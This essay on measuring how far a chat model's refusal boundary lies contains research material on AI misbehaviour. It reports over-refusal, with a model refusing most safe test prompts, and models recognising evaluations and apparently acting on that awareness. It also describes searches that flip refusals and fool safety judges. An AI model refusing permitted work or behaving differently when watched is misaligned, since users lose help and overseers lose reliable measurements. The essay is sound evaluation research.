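The failure in this example is mild. The filter *D*(*x*) = min(*x*, 0.5) is continuous, leaves safe prompts alone and keeps every score at or below 0.5. It fails only because completeness requires scores strictly below the threshold. A developer could set the threshold a little below the level where real harm begins, and Bhatt and colleagues agree that the theorem is harmless if responses at the threshold are benign.

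A stronger theorem shows that some prompts stay above the threshold, but it also requires the score to rise much more steeply across the boundary than it changes along the path on which the filter moves prompts. In the one-dimensional example, the two slopes are equal, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Bhatt and colleagues tested the stronger theorem on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a grid of scores built with MAP-Elites. Their first filter left every prompt unchanged, so the prediction that unsafe prompts would stay unsafe could not fail. They then designed a smooth filter that moved prompts along lines of nearly equal score, so it was unlikely to help much. They used the theorem to identify three grid cells that would stay unsafe under this filter, and all three did. Filters that did not have to be continuous and could move prompts up to eight cells left no unsafe cells. The mathematics is sound, and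 the proofs were checked by computer, but these tests are weak evidence that practical filters must leave unsafe regions.

Real prompts are also separate points, so the space is not connected and the main theorem does not apply directly. Bhatt and colleagues correctly respond that some continuous function passes through any finite set of measured scores, but the points between real prompts are not prompts that anyone can send.

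They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns an unsafe prompt *u* into a safe prompt *v*, then *u* and *v* both come out as *v*. A complete filter must therefore merge some prompts and lose information. This is not much of a defect, since a developer may be happy to replace every unsafe prompt with the same harmless one.

The theorem also does not cover filters that return an error for unsafe prompts and pass the rest unchanged, because these filters do not have to turn each unsafe prompt into a safe one. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude them from their result, along with safety training and checks on the model's output. Such a filter still has to identify which prompts are unsafe, and a small edit may be enough to make it pass a harmful request.

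## What a small or large distance does not show

The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes a prompt's meaning, as the prompts about Spanish rivers showed. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request that a complete rewording might preserve. A larger distance to the refusal boundary therefore does not always indicate greater safety.

A model should stop refusing once an edit makes the request harmless. The ideal margin for a harmful request is therefore its distance to the policy boundary. A larger margin means the model refuses some requests it should answer.

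### Two opposite errors

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two errors a classifier can make near an image it labels correctly. A sensitivity error occurs when a small change alters the classifier's label even though the true label is the same. An invariance error occurs when the classifier keeps its label after a small change to the image has made that label wrong. For example, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, but classifiers that were too resistant to change still labelled it 3.

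Enlarging the margin can replace one kind of error with another. Suppose the smallest change that alters an image's true label has size *ε*\*. If a classifier keeps the image's original label under every change up to some size above *ε*\*, it must mislabel the altered image. If it keeps the label only under smaller changes, it can still misclassify the image after a larger change that doesn't affect the true label.

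A better measure of distance would remove the conflict if it always put inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could label every new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example. A distance between prompts that matched the policy this well would be enough to determine which requests to refuse.

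They also tested a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% against any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered images within that limit to try to change the digit people saw. The classifier's labels matched people's on 60% of the images altered by a program and on 12% of those altered by hand, and the latter is about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The certificate was still valid, because it guaranteed only that the classifier's label would stay the same.

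Training for larger margins can make this worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to invariance errors than undefended ones. Ordinary networks make these errors too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) could alter the class-determining content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. The distance between the original and altered images in activation space would then be zero, although they show different things.

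Over-refusal can be the same kind of error in a chat model. When safety training made Qwen3-8B refuse most of XSTest's safe prompts, the model was probably ignoring differences that should have changed its answer. Refusal boundary entropy would not detect this, because it is zero if the model refuses everything.

These results are a good reason not to maximize the margin, but it can still be useful to measure. An evaluator can report two distances. One is the smallest change that flips the refusal without changing what is requested, which should be large. The other is the smallest change in meaning that the model responds to correctly, which should be small.

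Matched prompts, such as López-Ávila and colleagues' political pairs, are useful for the second measurement. The researchers also generated harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "shoot" in competitive games and "liquidate assets" in venture capital.

The effect of an edit also depends on which words it replaces. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes tests on 147 harmful behaviours, with each request split into its topic, the action requested and the level of detail. Neutralising the action changed the acceptance rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. This order held in six open-weight models, but neutralising the action had the opposite effect in Mistral-7B. The rewrites also changed the wording and sometimes made it less natural, so meaning may not explain the whole difference.

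### Edits that models ignore

Language models also make invariance errors on ordinary tasks. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They applied up to ten successive edits to each problem, collected 11,853 answers, and ran each program on the tests for the original problem.

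The table shows the results when the function the model had to write kept its original name.

| Type of edit | Should the program change? | Programs that passed the original tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% of the remaining words at each step | Not necessarily | 85% |
| Replace a common word with an obscure term, such as "characters" with "phonemes" | Unclear | 56% |
| Reverse a key word, such as "max" to "min" | Yes | 46% |

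A program that passes the original tests after a reversal has usually ignored the edit. The researchers count the 54% that failed those tests as having adapted, but a program can also fail because it is wrong. Models failed around 8% to 15% of the problems before any edits, so fewer than 54% may have understood the new task. The figure also combines prompts with different numbers of reversals. The pass rate fell as reversals accumulated, so models probably adapted less often to a single reversal.

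The final prompts had lost about 65% of their text, rather than the 90% the paper reports, because each of the ten deletions removed a tenth of the text that remained.

This is partly because the models relied on the function's name, which often described the original task. Replacing it with a neutral word lowered pass rates by 10 to 21 percentage points, and after reversals the rate fell to 34%. With the name present, the reversed prompts were contradictory, and a person might also have taken "min" for a mistake.

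The study shows that a model's answer can stay the same after an edit because the model overlooked the edit. An evaluator who tests only harmless rewordings would count this as robustness. However, the study did not test refusals, and it used models from 2025 on well-known problems whose solutions they may have memorised.

### When the search is at fault

A large measured distance may mean only that the search was poor. The best-known cause is gradient masking, which a developer can produce in the earlier two-input classifier by adding a step that first rounds both inputs to whole numbers. Without this step, the classifier computes *f* = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 5, and its boundary is 4 units from the point (3, 4).

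With rounding, a tiny move no longer changes *f*, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and DeepFool has no direction to follow. The nearest flip is now about 3.5 units away, near (0.5, 1.5), which is slightly closer than before the rounding, but an evaluator might take DeepFool's failure as evidence that the classifier is extremely robust. A search that follows the gradient of the classifier without rounding flips the label after about 4.2 units.

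In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used substitutes of this kind to break defences that had seemed to work against standard attacks. Masking can also happen unintentionally. A product filter that returns only "blocked" or "allowed" gives a search no gradient, and the flat stable regions in a language model's activations give it a very weak one. If a search with less access finds a shorter distance than one with full access to the weights, the gradient may be masked.

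Later work on adaptive evaluation, in which the evaluator designs the search around the defence, supports the same conclusion. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested a classifier that decides whether a chat model's answers are harmful. A search through a fixed list of framings changed 1 of 15 correct verdicts (6.7%), while a search using the classifier's gradients changed 21 of 30 (70%) with a small computing budget. The samples are small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The true rate for the fixed-list search could be as high as about 32%, while the 95% interval for the gradient search runs from 54% to 86%.

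If the judge is right that a refusal flipped, the distance found by the search is an upper bound on the margin, the smallest distance that flips the refusal. A short distance therefore proves that the refusal is fragile, however poor the search was.

An average distance can also mislead if it leaves out failed searches. Suppose a search flips all 100 of one model's refusals with five-word edits. On a second model, it flips 10 refusals with three-word edits and finds no edit of 20 words or fewer that flips the other 90. Averaging only the successes gives 5 words for the first model and 3 for the second, which makes the second model look easier to flip even though most of its refusals held. Counting each failure as "more than 20 words" and reporting the median avoids this.

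### Attackers can make large changes

Someone trying to misuse a chat model has no reason to limit themselves to changing three words of an earlier prompt. They can rewrite the request completely or spread it over several messages. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued more generally that research on small perturbations rarely matched what real attackers could do.

Limiting the size of the edits is still useful for diagnosis. If a refusal disappears when someone corrects a typing error, the model depends on details that should not matter, whether or not an attacker would use that edit. Ordinary users also make such changes all the time, so a model with small margins will be inconsistent even when nobody is attacking it.

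Maloyan gives a more formal reply with a theorem that covers only attacks that make small changes. Let *R* be the expected probability that a decision survives a small change to the input. Under the theorem's assumptions, the vulnerability to such attacks is at most 1 − *R*, so a decision that survives 95% of the time is at most 5% vulnerable. The changes used to calculate *R* have to represent what an attacker would choose, so an average over random changes would not support the bound. For other attacks, Maloyan offers a model fitted to data instead of a proof.

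There seems to be little direct evidence on whether a margin predicts the success of other kinds of attack on refusals, and the indirect evidence suggests that it may not. One digit classifier had a larger margin in the L-infinity norm but not in other norms. When two models were given the same fine-tuning, the one that started with the higher VISAGE score gave more harmful answers afterwards.

In another example, a gradient search changed most of the verdicts it targeted in Gao's classifier, although wrapping harmful answers in harmless text had rarely changed them. At least one of Gao's four wrappers changed the classifier's verdict in 3.4% of cases, compared with 57% to 100% for three chat models used as judges. An evaluator who tested only the wrappers would have called the classifier robust.

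Researchers could measure refusal margins in a few dozen models and check directly whether the margins predict the success of attacks not used to measure them. Until someone does this, it is safest to assume that a margin applies only to the kind of change used to measure it.

### What a flipped refusal is worth

A search ends when a judge classifies the model's answer as complying with the request, so the judge's mistakes cause errors in the measured distance. Gao compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers, measuring precision (the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged).

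| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% |

Gao did not tune the instructions for the three chat models, which may explain some of their low recall. Placing one refusal sentence before a harmful answer also changed between 39% and 88% of the models' correct verdicts. The wording of a refusal can change separately from the decision to refuse, as with the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, so a judge that relies on wording can mistake compliance for refusal or refusal for compliance.

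Gao suggests multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but not missed cases. The full correction is

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

The last two terms multiply the reported rate by 0.86 for the HarmBench classifier and by 5.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, so Qwen2.5-7B's reported rates would be far too low.

Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. About 45% of Gao's answers were harmful, and the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the rest. If only 5% of answers were harmful and the classifier made errors at the same rates, just one in four flagged answers would be harmful. Harmful answers are often rare in a boundary search because most of its attempts fail.

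Testing more edits makes a false flip more likely. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of refusals as compliance, a search that tests 100 edits has an 87% chance of at least one false flip, which would make the reported distance too short. A judge that misses real compliance makes the distance too long, because the search continues past the point where the model first complied.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on the answers that matter most here, those that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Human labelers considered only 1,437 of these 6,642 answers (22%) harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its description of the scores supports these counts.) On a balanced subset, four other judges were right only slightly more often on average than the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement between judges was not a reliable sign that they were right.

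This seems to conflict with Gao's finding that the HarmBench classifier, one of the same four judges, was 90% accurate. The results probably differ mainly because the judges were tested on different kinds of answers. Gao's set included plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, while the other study started from flagged answers and so excluded nearly all refusals. A search also stops at a flagged answer, so the other study's less favourable figure is more relevant here. That study's researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

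Even when a change flips a refusal, the model's answer can have no useful content, which is sometimes called empty compliance. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) found that existing scoring methods greatly overstated jailbreak success compared with human judgement, partly because getting round a refusal tended to make the model less capable.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the lost quality without producing anything dangerous. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, including school maths problems, and then checked how accurate the models were once the refusals had been bypassed. Their measure is

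loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) / original accuracy

A drop in a model's accuracy from 90% to 45% counts as a 50% loss. The losses ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even among methods that ended refusals about equally often. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6. They also found that the loss tended to grow with the amount of text added.

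Lost quality is therefore becoming a weaker protection. The distance to the first answer that isn't a refusal is still informative about the refusal boundary, but to assess harm, an evaluator also needs the distance to the first answer that a person would find useful.

### Comparing one model with another

Two models can have different distances for reasons unrelated to safety. If one model's tokeniser keeps a word as a single token and another's splits it into four, replacing that word counts as one change in the first model and up to four in the second. Counting edited words or characters avoids this problem.

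Distances between embeddings are harder to compare across models because each model has its own scale. If a developer multiplies both inputs of the two-input classifier by 10 and divides the weights by 10, the point (3, 4) becomes (30, 40) and *f* becomes 0.3*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂ − 5. The classifier makes the same decisions, but the point's distance to the boundary grows from 4 to 40.

Dividing by the length of the input fixes this case, since 4/5 and 40/50 are both 0.8. It fails if the coordinates' scales change by different amounts. Multiplying only *x*₂ by 10, and dividing its weight by 10, leaves the decisions the same but puts the boundary 6.6 units from (3, 40), a relative distance of 0.16. The numbers in real models' embeddings can differ in scale in the same way, so it is doubtful that even relative distances can be compared across models.

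Differences in system prompts and external filters can also distort a comparison. For example, an older Mistral model's VISAGE score fell sharply without its default system prompt.

Judges can also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to unmodified harmful requests ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A difference between two models' distances could therefore come from the judge.

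Most of these problems disappear when a developer compares a model before and after an update, using the same tokeniser, prompts, search and judge. Embedding scales can still shift during training, so text distances are safer than embedding distances. For models from different companies, ranking them on a shared set of text edits is more reliable than comparing their numerical distances.

### Tests that a model recognises

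A distance measured in a test may not apply in ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes its pre-release testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

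A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic's audit used a stricter measure, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of transcripts, an analysis of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a particular choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. After testing two earlier Claude models for sabotage of safety research, AISI likewise wrote that it could not rule out that such awareness had affected their behaviour.

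None of these tests measured refusal margins, but boundary-search prompts may be especially easy for a model to recognise as tests, because they often combine an obviously harmful request with odd wording and no context. If recognising a test makes the model more cautious, the measured margin will be larger than in ordinary use. The measured margin will be too small if the model complies more readily because it treats the request as having no real consequences.

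An evaluator can partly check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test by placing the same requests in realistic conversations and measuring the distances again. A large difference would mean that the original distances describe the test better than ordinary use. A small difference is weaker evidence that they apply to ordinary use, because the model may recognise both versions as tests.

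### What to state alongside a distance

A reader can interpret a refusal distance only if the report gives enough detail to repeat the measurement:

- The exact model version and date, the system prompt, and whether any filters were active.
- The unit of distance and how the evaluator scaled it. For tokens, this includes the tokeniser, and for activations, the layer and token position.
- Which edits the search could make, and who or what checked that the request stayed the same.
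- The search methods, the access they had, the number of attempts, and how often they solved similar problems with known answers.
- The refusal threshold, the sampling temperature, the number of answers per prompt, and how often the unedited prompt flipped under the same settings.
- The judge's precision and recall on human-labelled answers from the same model, including answers close to the boundary.
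- The full spread of distances, with failed searches counted as "more than" the largest change tried.
- Results for edits that should change the model's decision.

For example, an evaluator might report that a search flipped 120 of 200 refusals, that two people confirmed each flip, and that the median distance was at most six substituted words. If the model still refused 40% of the prompts after an edit made them harmless, some of its apparent robustness would be over-refusal.
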